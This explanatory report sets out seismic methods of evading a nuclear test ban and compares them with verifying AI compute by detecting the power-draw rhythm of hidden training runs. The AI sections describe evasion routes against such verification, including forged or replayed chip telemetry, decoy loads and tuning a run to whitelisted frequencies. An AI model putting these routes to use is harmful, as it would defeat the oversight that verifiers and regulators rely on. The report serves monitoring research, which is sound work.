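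In an ordinary underground test, the device sits in a tightly filled hole. The explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock and drives it outwards, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the same device explodes in a large enough cavity, most of its energy raises the pressure of the gas inside, and the rock springs back without permanent damage. The seismic waves are then weaker, an effect seismologists call decoupling. The decoupling factor is the number by which the amplitude of the waves is divided. Once the cavity is large enough for the rock to stay elastic, making it larger does not further reduce the amplitude at low frequencies.

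Since magnitude is the logarithm of amplitude, the fall in magnitude is

Δmb = log₁₀(decoupling factor)

Reducing the seismic amplitude by a factor of 70 lowers the body-wave magnitude (mb) by 1.85. An explosion that would normally register at mb 4.0, roughly one kiloton in hard rock, would register at about mb 2.2.

Only two nuclear tests provide good measurements of how much a cavity muffles seismic waves. In 1966 the United States fired Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, in a salt cavity in Mississippi left by an earlier 5.3-kiloton test called Salmon. In 1976 the Soviet Union fired 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, in a salt cavity left by a 64-kiloton test in 1971. The 1971 test registered at mb 6.06, so if amplitude grows in proportion to yield, an ordinary test of 8 to 10 kilotons there would have registered at about 5.2. The 1976 test registered at 4.06 because the cavity muffled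 the waves considerably, though it was too small for full decoupling. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the test, and news reports promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

| Explosion | Decoupling factor | Fall in magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Sterling, nuclear, in salt | about 72 | 1.9 |
| Azgir 1976, nuclear, in salt | 12 to 15 | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Small chemical explosions in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 1.3 to 1.6 |

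A third case, a small American test in soft rock in 1985 called Mill Yard, is in dispute. The Office of Technology Assessment gave it a factor of 70, but the National Research Council considers the factor uncertain. The ordinary explosion used for comparison was about 100 times larger and in a different place.

An evader could not have predicted these results well. Before Sterling, a computer model predicted a factor of about 125. Later models, adjusted to fit Sterling, predicted 50 to 65 for Azgir, so an evader who relied on them would have produced waves roughly four times as strong as planned. The factor drops steeply once the yield is too large for the cavity. In a cavity that is much too small, an explosion can produce stronger waves than it would in a filled hole.

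Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. A decoupled explosion has a higher corner frequency, above which its amplitude falls, than an ordinary explosion of the same yield. In one calculation for 10 kilotons, the corner was at 2 Hz for the ordinary explosion and 12.5 Hz for the decoupled one, so the decoupling factor shrank from 70 to about 15 at 10 Hz. Recordings of Salmon and Sterling, scaled to one kiloton, show a factor of about 7 at 20 Hz, although the instruments that recorded Salmon were unreliable above that frequency. Stations at regional distances often detect waves of up to 20 Hz in areas that transmit them well, including most of Russia and all of North Korea.

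Even if decoupling weakens its seismic waves by the full factor of 70, a one-kiloton explosion still produces waves like those of an ordinary explosion of about 15 tons. According to the National Research Council, the treaty's own network can detect an explosion of that size at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site.

The tester also has to dig a very large cavity in secret and dispose of the rock or brine. The cavity may collapse, and radioactive gas may escape through cracks, which is more likely than in an ordinary test, where the explosion melts the surrounding rock. Reusing a cavity left by an earlier explosion would avoid the digging, but only an ordinary explosion 14 to 20 times larger than the planned test leaves enough room. Monitors know where all the larger cavities of this kind are, and earthquakes are very rare there, so any event nearby would attract attention.

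### Weak and porous rock

A tester can shrink the seismic signal more cheaply by choosing rock that absorbs energy. Dry alluvium, a loose sediment, can reduce the seismic waves about tenfold, or one unit of magnitude, because its air-filled pores collapse under the blast. Other weak rocks reduce the waves about threefold, or half a unit.

In 1979 the Soviet Union set off a 0.3-kiloton nuclear explosion in sandstone inside a Ukrainian coal mine. An array of seismometers in Norway recorded it at magnitude 3.3, about what a 0.1-kiloton explosion would have produced in hard rock. One analyst later cited it as an evasive test. The National Research Council replied that seismologists had detected it, and that the soft rock explained its low magnitude without any decoupling.

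The Office of Technology Assessment thought hiding a test in alluvium was feasible only below 1 or 2 kilotons, because few places in the Soviet Union had thick enough alluvium. The ground above such a test may also sink and leave a visible crater.

Weak rock does not disguise an explosion as an earthquake. Stevens and Day's work on mb:Ms implies that an explosion in porous rock sends out weaker surface waves, relative to its P waves, than one in granite. A tester who chooses porous rock to reduce the signal therefore makes it more typical of an explosion on this discriminant, provided the surface waves are still strong enough to measure.

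### Hiding in the waves of an earthquake

An evader could put a device in the ground, wait for a nearby earthquake and fire while the earthquake's waves are still passing. Those waves might hide the explosion's signal but would not change it. Both official reviews rejected the idea. Nobody can predict earthquakes, so the device might have to stay in the ground for years before a large one occurred nearby. An explosion also sends out relatively more high-frequency energy, which analysts can separate from a distant earthquake's lower-frequency waves by filtering. Arrays of seismometers can separate waves that arrive from different directions.

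Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025) tested this reasoning on real recordings. Few recordings contain both an explosion and an earthquake, so the researchers scaled down the waveforms of Nevada explosions to imitate smaller ones and added them to recordings from an array in the same state. They ran a correlation detector, which searches the data for a close match to the waveform of a known explosion. The detector found a shallow 1.7-ton explosion 97% of the time in ordinary background noise, but only 37% of the time when earthquake waves overlapped with the explosion's.

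The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025) explains that the earthquakes occurred within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the explosion. Earthquakes can also hide each other. When events in a swarm overlapped, the detection rate fell from 92% to 16%, which suggests that catalogues leave out many small earthquakes.

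These results weaken the 2012 conclusion but do not overturn it. The data already came from an array, one of the remedies the National Research Council had relied on. The estimate of "years" of waiting was also for a large earthquake, and much smaller, more frequent ones may be enough to hide a very small explosion. In a region with ten suitable earthquakes a day, the 100 seconds after each would add up to about 1% of the day. A test fired at random would seldom fall within those periods, but an evader who was ready to fire could wait for the next earthquake.

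But 1.7 tons is tiny. It corresponds to a fully decoupled nuclear test of about 120 tons, and a larger explosion would stand out better from the same earthquakes. The study also used a single array, and the two sets of waves would overlap differently at stations in other directions. However, a detector needs the signal from an earlier nearby explosion as its pattern, which a verifier would not have for a new test site. Carmichael thinks that small earthquakes near North Korea's test site, which are more common than seismologists had realised, could measurably reduce the chance of detection there. But an earthquake is unlikely to hide a test completely, since monitors also look for other evidence such as radioactive gas. The Los Alamos National Laboratory, where all three researchers work, says only that earthquakes could obscure tests "in some scenarios".

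Overlapping waves can spoil a discriminant even when the verifier detects the event. This happened by accident when the automated analysis of Pakistan's 1998 test mixed in waves from an earthquake.

### Hiding behind a mine blast

As cover for a nuclear test, a mine blast has a great advantage over an earthquake because the evader can choose when it happens. Some blasts use more than ten kilotons of chemical explosive. But shaking the surroundings wastes energy that miners want to use to break rock, so they divide nearly every large charge into small ones, typically under 100 kilograms each, and fire them in sequence. This practice, called ripple firing, typically reduces the seismic waves to between a thirtieth and a hundredth of what a single explosion of the same total size would produce. A nuclear device releases its energy all at once, so its waves stand out unless the device is very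 small.

A 1993 study combined recordings of mine blasts with recordings of single explosions and found several features that would reveal the single shot. It concluded that a hidden explosion should be no more than 10% of the blast's size. The largest routine mining events in 2007 and 2008 had a body-wave magnitude (mb) of about 3.9 or 4.0. Using 3.9, the National Research Council estimated that such events could conceal a nuclear explosion of 20 to 60 tons, though the summary of its report gives a looser limit of a few hundred tons.

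The mine itself also attracts attention, because only a few regions regularly produce blasts above mb 3.5, and monitors have so many recordings from them that they can easily compare an unusual event with the routine ones. The nuclear device would have to be deep underground to contain its radioactivity, whereas the largest mine blasts are near the surface and send low-frequency sound through the air. A verifier may be able to estimate how much of the explosion took place at depth by comparing this sound with the seismic waves. Carrying out the mine blast and the nuclear test together could involve thousands of people.

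The Office of Technology Assessment worried more about decoupling combined with mining. If a state decoupled a test of 1 to 5 kilotons and set off an industrial blast at the same time, the blast could mask the remaining signal or provide an innocent explanation for it. Bowers and Selby point out that seismic waves alone cannot distinguish a single chemical explosion from a nuclear one, so the explanation would be hard to disprove without radioactive traces or a site inspection. Every seismic discriminant would still work, since the verifier would correctly identify an explosion, but the verifier could not use them to show that it broke the treaty.

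### Imitating an earthquake

In one proposed scheme, the evader targets a discriminant by firing several devices over a few seconds instead of one. A body-wave magnitude (mb) based on the first cycle of the P wave would reflect only the first device, while the slow surface waves from all the devices would add together and raise the surface-wave magnitude (Ms). With ten devices of equal yield, Ms could rise by one unit relative to mb, enough to move an average explosion well into the earthquake range.

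The trick works only if the verifier measures a single cycle. Over several cycles, the later charges also contribute to mb, and the event looks like an explosion again. The sequence also resembles an earthquake only over a certain range of distances, so a well-spread network would record contradictory evidence. The National Research Council dates the idea to about 40 years before its report, when seismologists identified events from waves at only two periods, about 1 second and 20 seconds. Modern instruments record a broad range of periods.

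The scheme also requires several devices, and their combined signal is easier to detect than a single device's. The scheme should have little effect on the P/S ratio, because each explosion still pushes outwards.

However, spreading an explosion out can make it look more like an earthquake. *Identifying Seismic Events* notes that ripple-fired mine blasts give signals rather like those of small earthquakes, because both sources extend over a wide area. Research at the time suggested that recordings at 30 to 50 Hz could distinguish the blasts from earthquakes, but such recordings require nearby stations.

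### Whether a muffled explosion still looks like one

Three of these schemes, decoupling, weak rock and masking, mainly make a test harder to detect. In theory, decoupling should not affect the mb:Ms discriminant. The waves used to measure mb and Ms, at about 1 Hz and 0.05 Hz, are both in the frequency range where the decoupling factor has its full value. Both magnitudes should therefore fall by the same amount, leaving the difference between them unchanged.

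The Office of Technology Assessment went further and argued that a decoupled explosion would look very much like an explosion, because it breaks little rock and releases no stress stored in the ground. On mb:Ms, however, Xu and colleagues' account of the North Korean tests suggests that a decoupled explosion would look more like an earthquake, because an explosion that breaks less rock would have a higher Ms relative to its mb.

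The P/S ratio is even more doubtful, because no real cavity is round enough for the push on the rock to be perfectly symmetrical. Stevens, Xu and Baker, in *Analysis of Shear Wave Generation by Decoupled and Partially Coupled Explosions*, report that every decoupled explosion has produced S waves, even close to the source. They modelled Sterling, whose cavity had a flat floor of salt that had melted and hardened again. The blast hit the floor and the round walls at different times and with different force, and the calculated S waves matched many of the recorded ones well.

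Comparing the decoupled Sterling test with Salmon gives the most direct evidence that decoupling can lower the P/S ratio. Nelson and Creasy (2025), in *Shear-Wave Radiation Patterns from Explosive and Earthquake Sources in Scattering, Heterogeneous Media*, note that Salmon produced no observable S waves nearby, but Sterling, in the same place, did. Their simulations show that uneven rock close to an explosion can also create S waves and lower its P/S ratio to values typical of earthquakes. The effect was strong when wave speeds and density around the source varied by 25%, and weaker when they varied by 10%, which is closer to ordinary crust.

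It is unclear how much this matters to a verifier. Stevens and his co-workers analysed Sterling recordings made within several hundred metres of the explosion, but verifiers usually measure P/S at hundreds of kilometres, after the waves have scattered and partly converted into other wave types. Two chemical explosions in the same Nevada borehole produced almost identical waves, even though the first could have damaged the rock. At Azgir, Stevens and colleagues compared an ordinary test with small ones in the water-filled cavity it left. The P and S spectra were similar, apart from a peak near 9 Hz in the P waves from the cavity shots. Water transmits far more of the blast than air does, so these shots are an imperfect guide to a hidden test. The measurements show that decoupling can change P/S, but they do not establish that it would make an explosion look like an earthquake at a distant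 station.

A smaller signal is harder to identify even if every ratio stays the same. An average explosion of mb 4.0 has an Ms of about 2.6. Decoupling by a factor of 70 would reduce these to about 2.2 and 0.8. Surface waves that weak are normally lost in the noise, in which case the mb:Ms discriminant could not be used. A smaller event must also be distinguished from more earthquakes. *Identifying Seismic Events* estimates that 170,000 earthquakes a year reach mb 2.5, more than twenty times the number that reach mb 4.0. A decoupled test of 1 to 10 kilotons resembles a chemical blast of 10 to 100 tons or an earthquake of magnitude 2 to 3.

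Bowers and Selby estimate that, with distant stations, verifiers can identify an event only if it is about half a magnitude unit larger than the smallest they can detect. The gap can be wider with better networks. The Office of Technology Assessment expected stations inside the Soviet Union to detect events down to mb 2.0 to 2.5, but cautiously put the threshold for reliable identification at 3.5, mainly because of the many chemical explosions below that level. A decoupled one-kiloton test would fall into this gap. The borehole explosions near Mount St Helens suggest that a dense local network could use P/S to tell explosions from earthquakes across much of the gap, but P/S would not separate a nuclear explosion from a chemical one.

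### What the official assessments concluded

The Office of Technology Assessment judged that monitors with stations only outside the Soviet Union could identify ordinary tests down to about 1 kiloton. When it allowed for evasion by decoupling, the smallest test it thought a treaty could verify rose to about 10 kilotons. It expected stations inside the country and rules on chemical explosions to lower that limit.

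By 2002, a National Research Council report had concluded that a state could not confidently hide a test above 1 or 2 kilotons from a fully working treaty network. The Council's 2012 report found that decoupling and mine masking were the only evasion methods that deserved serious discussion, apart from keeping tests too small to detect. Its seismologists did not think countries of concern could credibly use decoupling to reduce the seismic signal of a 1 to 10 kiloton test by a factor of 50 to 100. They thought a cautious evader testing in hard rock would assume a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and stay below half a kiloton.

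These judgements combine seismology with estimates of how much risk a government would accept. Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012) wrote in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that technically informed defence experts still disagreed about them after the report came out.

US officials have accused China of testing in secret, but Rombach and Wirth treat the allegation as unconfirmed in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit*. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The explosives were in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test, Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. New measurements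 are badly needed because most of the data on decoupled nuclear explosions are decades old. But chemical explosives have a lower energy density than a nuclear device, and seismologists are still unsure how to convert a decoupling factor from one to the other.

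## The rhythm that training leaves in power draw

A nuclear explosion produces one short burst of waves for a verifier to analyse, while a large training run repeats the same cycle of work for days or months. Each cycle often takes about a second, so a run can repeat it more than 80,000 times in a day. The whole site's power draw rises and falls with each cycle, and the rate of these cycles is called the iteration cadence.

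### Why the chips rise and fall together

In synchronous training, chips draw close to their maximum power while they do arithmetic and much less while they wait for the gradient exchange. They all wait for the same exchange, so their power draw falls and rises at nearly the same time.

This timing matters more than the size of the swing on any one chip. Suppose 10,000 chips each have a power draw that swings up and down by 200 watts. If they move in step, the swings add up to 2 megawatts. If they vary independently, most of the rises and falls cancel out, and the total typically fluctuates by about 200 × √10,000 watts, or 20 kilowatts. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, apply the same rule to separate data centres that share one training job.

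Ordinary cloud computing benefits from this cancellation. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a cloud site runs tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs, and its total power changes slowly over minutes or hours. Every few seconds, at the end of an iteration, a large training cluster may shed 80 to 95% of its load in a fraction of a second. Less predictable drops come every few minutes, when the chips save a copy of the model or recover from a fault.

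Servers that generate text for many users also work in steps, but they aren't synchronized with each other, and each server's mix of requests keeps changing. New prompts arrive at random and cause short bursts of extra power. Kimpson and colleagues model this load as noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with a 0.1-second burst for a new prompt every 12.5 seconds on average. They deliberately made the noise strong by treating the load as a single server, so that no fluctuations cancel out. In their simulations, inference fluctuates more strongly than training at the relevant frequencies but has no regular beat, so the verifier has to look for regularity rather than large swings.

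Grid engineers have recorded such a rhythm at a data-centre substation on the grid of Dominion Energy, a US electricity company. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes power swings there that were noticed after a nearby line went out of service. They first looked like a sign of instability, but longer records showed that the load itself was cycling. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that the cycle repeated at about 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds, in a record covering about a year. A data centre's rhythm can therefore reach the grid, though a cycling load is not necessarily caused by AI training.

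In most descriptions of training, power dips during the gradient exchange. Chaudhary and colleagues instead describe a brief spike, as traffic saturates the network. Either pattern would repeat once per iteration.

### A model with two phases

Few power measurements from large AI sites are public. When an attendee at a webinar run by NASPI (2026), a network of grid-measurement specialists, asked about real training waveforms, others replied that data-centre recordings were "very hard to come by". Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested their detector on simulated power draw. They simulated the training load with a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which examines whether AI sites could set off oscillations across a power grid.

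The model divides each iteration into a computing phase and a synchronising phase:

length of iteration = 1 / [f₀(1 + ξ)]

power while computing = P(1 + a)

power while synchronising = P(0.7 + b)

Here P is the run's usual power while computing, on top of the site's constant load, and f₀ is the cadence, between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The terms ξ, a and b are small random variations that change with every iteration, with standard deviations of 0.1 for ξ and 0.05 for a and b. Computing fills 55 to 80% of each iteration, and power drops by about 30% on average while the chips synchronise.

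For example, suppose a run has a cadence of 1 Hz, a P of 100 megawatts and a computing phase that fills 70% of each cycle. Without the random variations, each cycle draws 100 megawatts for 0.7 seconds and 70 megawatts for 0.3 seconds, which averages 91 megawatts.

The 30% figure may understate the drop. *EasyRider* reports a much larger one, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) also describes chips falling to near-idle power during the exchange. A larger drop would make the rhythm easier to detect.

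The choice of frequency range is less cautious. The same paper cites measurements on production clusters of Nvidia H100 chips in which the swings repeated at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. Kimpson and colleagues search between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. If an iteration takes longer than 3.3 seconds, its main rhythm lies below that range, and the verifier would have to search lower frequencies and analyse longer stretches of data at a time.

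Kimpson and colleagues made one change to the model. They let the cadence drift gradually away from f₀ and back, because the speed of a real run varies. Overheating chips, busy processors and congested network links can slow training by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours, and every other chip has to wait for the slow one.

### Three places to measure

The idea of recognising a computer's work from its power draw predates the current interest in AI. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues measured the power entering an IBM server 200 times a second to identify which of a known set of programs was running. They scored 98% for one version of the programs and 85% for another, on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. But the server ran only one program at a time, and the researchers had recorded all of the programs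 beforehand.

Three studies from 2026 try to recognise AI training from measurements taken at different points. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses on-chip telemetry. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a probe clamped around the cables that supply one chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulate a facility meter.

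| Measuring point | Study | Readings per second | Who controls the readings | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip telemetry | Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | Whoever runs the chip's software | Up to eight real chips at once |
| Probe on a supply cable | Gargiulo and Kulp | 10 million | The verifier | One real chip |
| Facility meter | Kimpson and colleagues | 20 in most tests | The verifier | A simulated site |

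The telemetry consists of nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and the amount of data moving in and out. Collecting them does not slow the chip down, and they do not include the model's weights or training data. But the verifier receives them through software, so an operator who controls that software can send invented numbers, or replay readings recorded during permitted work, while a hidden run continues.

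Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if special hardware prevents this. The chip would have to send its readings by a route the operator cannot alter, sign them so that nobody can substitute or replay them, and check that the monitoring software is genuine.

A meter outside the chip can expose some forged power readings. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's. During ordinary work, power at the wall was about 76 watts for the rest of the machine plus 0.97 watts for every watt the chip reported, with a typical error of 38 watts. On this machine, the plug would reveal telemetry that left out a few hundred watts used for real work, but not a forgery that reported roughly the right power.

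The supply-cable probe is a coil that picks up the magnetic field of the changing current. The operator can't forge its readings in software, but the verifier needs physical access to the cables of each monitored chip and probably a continuous presence on site.

A facility meter needs less access, but it measures many loads at once and records less detail. A chip can change its power draw within microseconds. According to Cheerla, the chip's power supply holds the incoming current steady for one or two mains cycles, so changes across a whole site take at least about 50 milliseconds. A facility meter therefore misses most of the fast fluctuations that the probe measures on a single chip. The once-a-second rhythm is slow enough for the meter to record, unless the site has equipment that smooths its power draw.

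Measurements could also come from the grid, beyond the operator's premises. Chaudhary and colleagues compare once-a-second power readings from several substations that supply data centres. They calculate how much of the total variation follows a single shared pattern. If N substations fluctuate by similar amounts and every pair has the correlation ρ, this share is

[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For three substations, the measure is a third when the loads are independent, 80% when their correlation is 0.7, and 100% when they move exactly together. The method distinguished synchronised from independent loads on a simulated grid. It would suit training spread over several sites, but it is designed for episodes of 10 to 30 seconds and samples too slowly to track a rhythm near 1 Hz.

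### Recognising training on a chip or a server

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as graphics and cryptocurrency mining, on nine models of Nvidia chip. They summarised each half-minute of telemetry in 166 numbers, including averages, variability and the growth of memory use. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then classified each half-minute as training or something else.

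The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. These figures cover the whole collection, which includes 421 disguised training runs. On undisguised work of a kind it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 97.6% of the time.

At a 3% error rate, with one reading every half-minute (2,880 a day), a chip that did no training would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A verifier would therefore have to combine many readings before drawing a conclusion. Rahman and Tajdari also did not test servers that answer many users at once, which a verifier would have to account for.

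Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of an Nvidia H200 chip's power draw. They ran 17 openly available language models, each in inference and in three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI loads, including an idle chip. One kind of training changed all the weights, another (LoRA) changed only a small set of added weights, and the third (gradient accumulation) processed several batches of text before each update. They tested a random forest on language models left out of its training data, and it sorted 97% of the recordings correctly into training, inference and non-AI work. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

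The optimizer update was the most useful clue. The chip does heavy arithmetic during the forward and backward passes, but during the update it probably spends most of its time moving stored numbers to and from memory, so the fluctuations in its current briefly become much weaker. Inference has no update and therefore no such quiet interval.

The method was still 94.6% accurate with about 38,000 readings a second instead of 10 million, because nearly all of the signal lies below 20 kHz. But a typical facility meter takes far fewer than 38,000 readings a second, and the coil does not respond to changes slower than 34 Hz, so a verifier could not simply apply the same method to the power of a whole site.

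The accuracy may also be lower in practice. All of the recordings came from one chip, and for inference the chip only processed whole prompts and generated no tokens. Prompt processing is a demanding comparison because it uses the same forward pass as training, but real servers also generate tokens. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A run that goes more than five seconds between updates could produce recordings without one.

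### Following a cadence that drifts

At the simulated site, one main job uses 90% of the AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) The main job is either a large training run or inference, and the detector has to identify which, despite the weak rhythms that the small jobs add to the power draw.

The simplest approach is to calculate a spectrum, which gives the strength of the fluctuations at each frequency, and look for a sharp peak. Kimpson and colleagues tried this with a spectrum divided into bands about 0.02 Hz wide. When the cadence was steady, nearly all of the rhythm's energy fell into a few bands, and the test detected 98% of training runs. When the cadence typically wandered by 0.1 Hz, the same energy spread over many bands and the peak shrank, so the test detected only 59%. It detected 23% when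 the drift was 0.4 Hz. A stricter test, which looks for a perfectly regular wave, detected at most 3% at any level of drift, because the ordinary variation in the length of iterations was enough to make it fail even without drift.

The alternative is to follow the rhythm as it moves. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, in which faint tones also change pitch. It works in three steps:

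1. **Short spectra.** The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames. Each lasts 16 seconds and starts 8 seconds after the one before. For each frame, it calculates a spectrum with 23 bands between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. **Contrast.** For every band, the program divides the power by the median of all 23 bands in that frame and takes the natural logarithm. A band with typical power has a contrast of zero, and one with 20 times the typical power has a contrast of 3. Dividing by the median prevents a general rise in the site's power from looking like a rhythm.
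3. **Best path.** The program looks for a path that passes through one band in each frame. It adds up the contrasts along the path and subtracts 1 for every band by which the path moves between frames:

score = (sum of contrasts − number of bands moved) / 36

If a rhythm with a contrast of 3 moves into the neighbouring band, a path that follows it gains 3 and loses 1 for moving. A path that stays put gains only about 0, so the best path follows the rhythm. In inference, the strongest band jumps around at random, and a path that follows it loses much of what it gains.

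There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. For each band in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends the surviving paths to the next frame.

The verifier raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. The tracker detected every simulated training run with up to 0.4 Hz of drift. It detected 99% of runs at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, an extreme drift for a cadence near 1 Hz. A benchmark test that was given the average spectra of both kinds of site detected every run, so the runs the tracker missed did contain enough signal to detect.

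Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 2 of 200 simulated inference recordings exceeded it, aiming for a false alarm rate of 1%. With so few recordings, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%.

### How often the meter must take a reading

A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to measure a rhythm correctly. With fewer, the readings show a slower rhythm that isn't there. If the cadence is 0.9 Hz and the meter takes one reading a second, each reading falls a little earlier in the cycle than the last, and the readings show a false rhythm of 0.1 Hz, which is outside the range the tracker searches. At one reading a second, the tracker's detection rate fell to 33%.

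Two readings a second were enough in the simulations, although they capture only rhythms below 1 Hz correctly. A 1.3 Hz rhythm appears as 0.7 Hz, but the tracker still finds it because 0.7 Hz is within the search range. At two readings a second, a meter that filters out fast changes before each reading would remove the 1.3 Hz rhythm, so such a meter needs about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the search.

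A filter is still worth having, because without one a slow meter can also make unrelated fast oscillations look like training. Cheerla describes a two-hour oscillation at about 14.7 Hz from a data centre's backup-power equipment. With two readings a second and no filter, an oscillation at exactly 14.7 Hz would also appear at 0.7 Hz.

Many meters report an average over a short period, which weakens fast rhythms. Averaging over τ seconds multiplies a rhythm of frequency f by

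|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Averaging power readings over half a second leaves 64% of the swing in a 1 Hz rhythm. Averaging over a full second removes it, because every reading covers one whole cycle. The tracker detected 94% of runs when given half-second averages and 32% when given one-second averages.

Grid operators already use suitable instruments, called phasor measurement units, which typically report 30 or 60 times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), a report from the US national laboratory PNNL, finds them highly effective for slow oscillations and less accurate for fast ones. On-chip telemetry at one reading a second is too slow to follow a rhythm near 1 Hz directly, so Rahman and Tajdari had to rely largely on other patterns, such as changes in memory use.

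### How far the simulations can be trusted

The 96% detection rate depends on how closely the simulated site resembles a real one. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements. It broadly agreed with public power traces and the experience of data-centre engineers, but they had no site-wide measurements to check the numbers against.

The inference part of the model has weaker support. Kimpson and colleagues designed it from descriptions of how servers schedule work and have not compared it with measured power. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on this part, and there will be more false alarms if real inference is more regular than in the model. Kimpson and colleagues recommend that a verifier set the threshold using recordings of the actual site from periods known to be free of training.

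Tests on a single chip can't show how strong the rhythm is when many chips train together. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one Nvidia A100, the rhythm changed the chip's power draw by only a few watts out of about 370. A single chip has no synchronising phase because it has no others to wait for. The team plans to use an external meter to measure many chips training together, but does not yet have the equipment.

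Grid engineers have a similar problem with their models of how data centres respond to grid faults. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents and found no case in which a model of a specific data centre had correctly predicted a measured disturbance that its makers had not used to adjust it.

### Innocent loads with the same rhythm

Even a perfect model of inference would not prevent all false alarms, because other work can follow the same schedule as training. Test-ban monitors have the same difficulty with chemical explosions.

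Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that do not train a model:

- a program that computes gradients but never updates the weights
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle of work
- inference with requests that arrive in regular pulses
- a power controller that switches up and down at 0.4 Hz
- a decoy that carries out every step of training and then discards the update

Three classifiers that used more information than the tracker's score alone had perfectly separated ordinary training from ordinary inference. All three classified each of these five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

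A better classifier would not solve this, because any method that uses only power readings must treat two loads with the same readings alike. Faster readings would help with some of the loads, since a probe on the chip might detect that the optimizer update is missing, but not with the decoy, which performs the update. The ordinary loads matter more in practice, because an operator who wants to hide training has no reason to run a decoy.

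At least one of them occurs on real hardware. The A100's own power controller produced a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the chip's load varied. This should matter less across a large site, because the controllers on separate chips are not synchronized and their rhythms mostly cancel out. However, the 0.40 Hz cycle on Dominion's grid falls in the same range, so frequency alone is not enough to identify a rhythm's cause.

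Some inference may be regular too. Operators sometimes use a group of servers only to process prompts, or run a model over a large batch of stored text when no user is waiting. The chips may then repeat forward passes and data transfers in step, much as in training.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could keep a list of rhythms with known innocent causes at each site and ignore alarms at those frequencies, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their own instruments. To make the list, the verifier would need access to the site's hardware. An operator who knew the list could then adjust a training run to match one of its frequencies.

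## Smoothing power for the grid's sake

A verifier would like the once-a-second rhythm of training to be strong and easy to measure, but grid operators and data-centre companies would like it to disappear. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA warned in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that the power swings of training keep growing. Companies have begun to remove these swings, which changes the signature even though they aren't trying to hide it.

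### Why the swings cause trouble

A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, but generators cannot change their output as fast as AI training changes its demand. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a modern 200 MW gas turbine that can change its output by about 0.5 MW a second. It would need a minute to follow a 30 MW swing, which a training run makes in a fraction of a second. In a recording from a 40 MW cluster, a fault made the power fall by up to 194 MW a second. When demand changes faster than supply can follow, the grid's voltage and frequency drift from their normal values.

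The regularity of the swings adds to the danger. Groups of generators in distant parts of a grid can oscillate against each other at 0.1 to 1 Hz, and a large load that rises and falls at the same rate can drive these oscillations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, has warned that AI training and electric arc furnaces are the loads most likely to do this, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026).

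Data-centre companies have their own reasons to smooth their power use. The swings may damage a site's electrical equipment, and *EasyRider* reports that some new data centres have been refused because of the instability that training can cause.

### Filler work during the pauses

One remedy is to have the chips run filler computation while they wait for each other. This is arithmetic whose results nobody uses, done only to keep the power draw up.

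*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this at a 150 MW site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The engineers considered starting the filler only when power dipped, but that would have required large changes to the training software, and their power readings arrived too slowly to trigger the filler in time. They chose to run it continuously.

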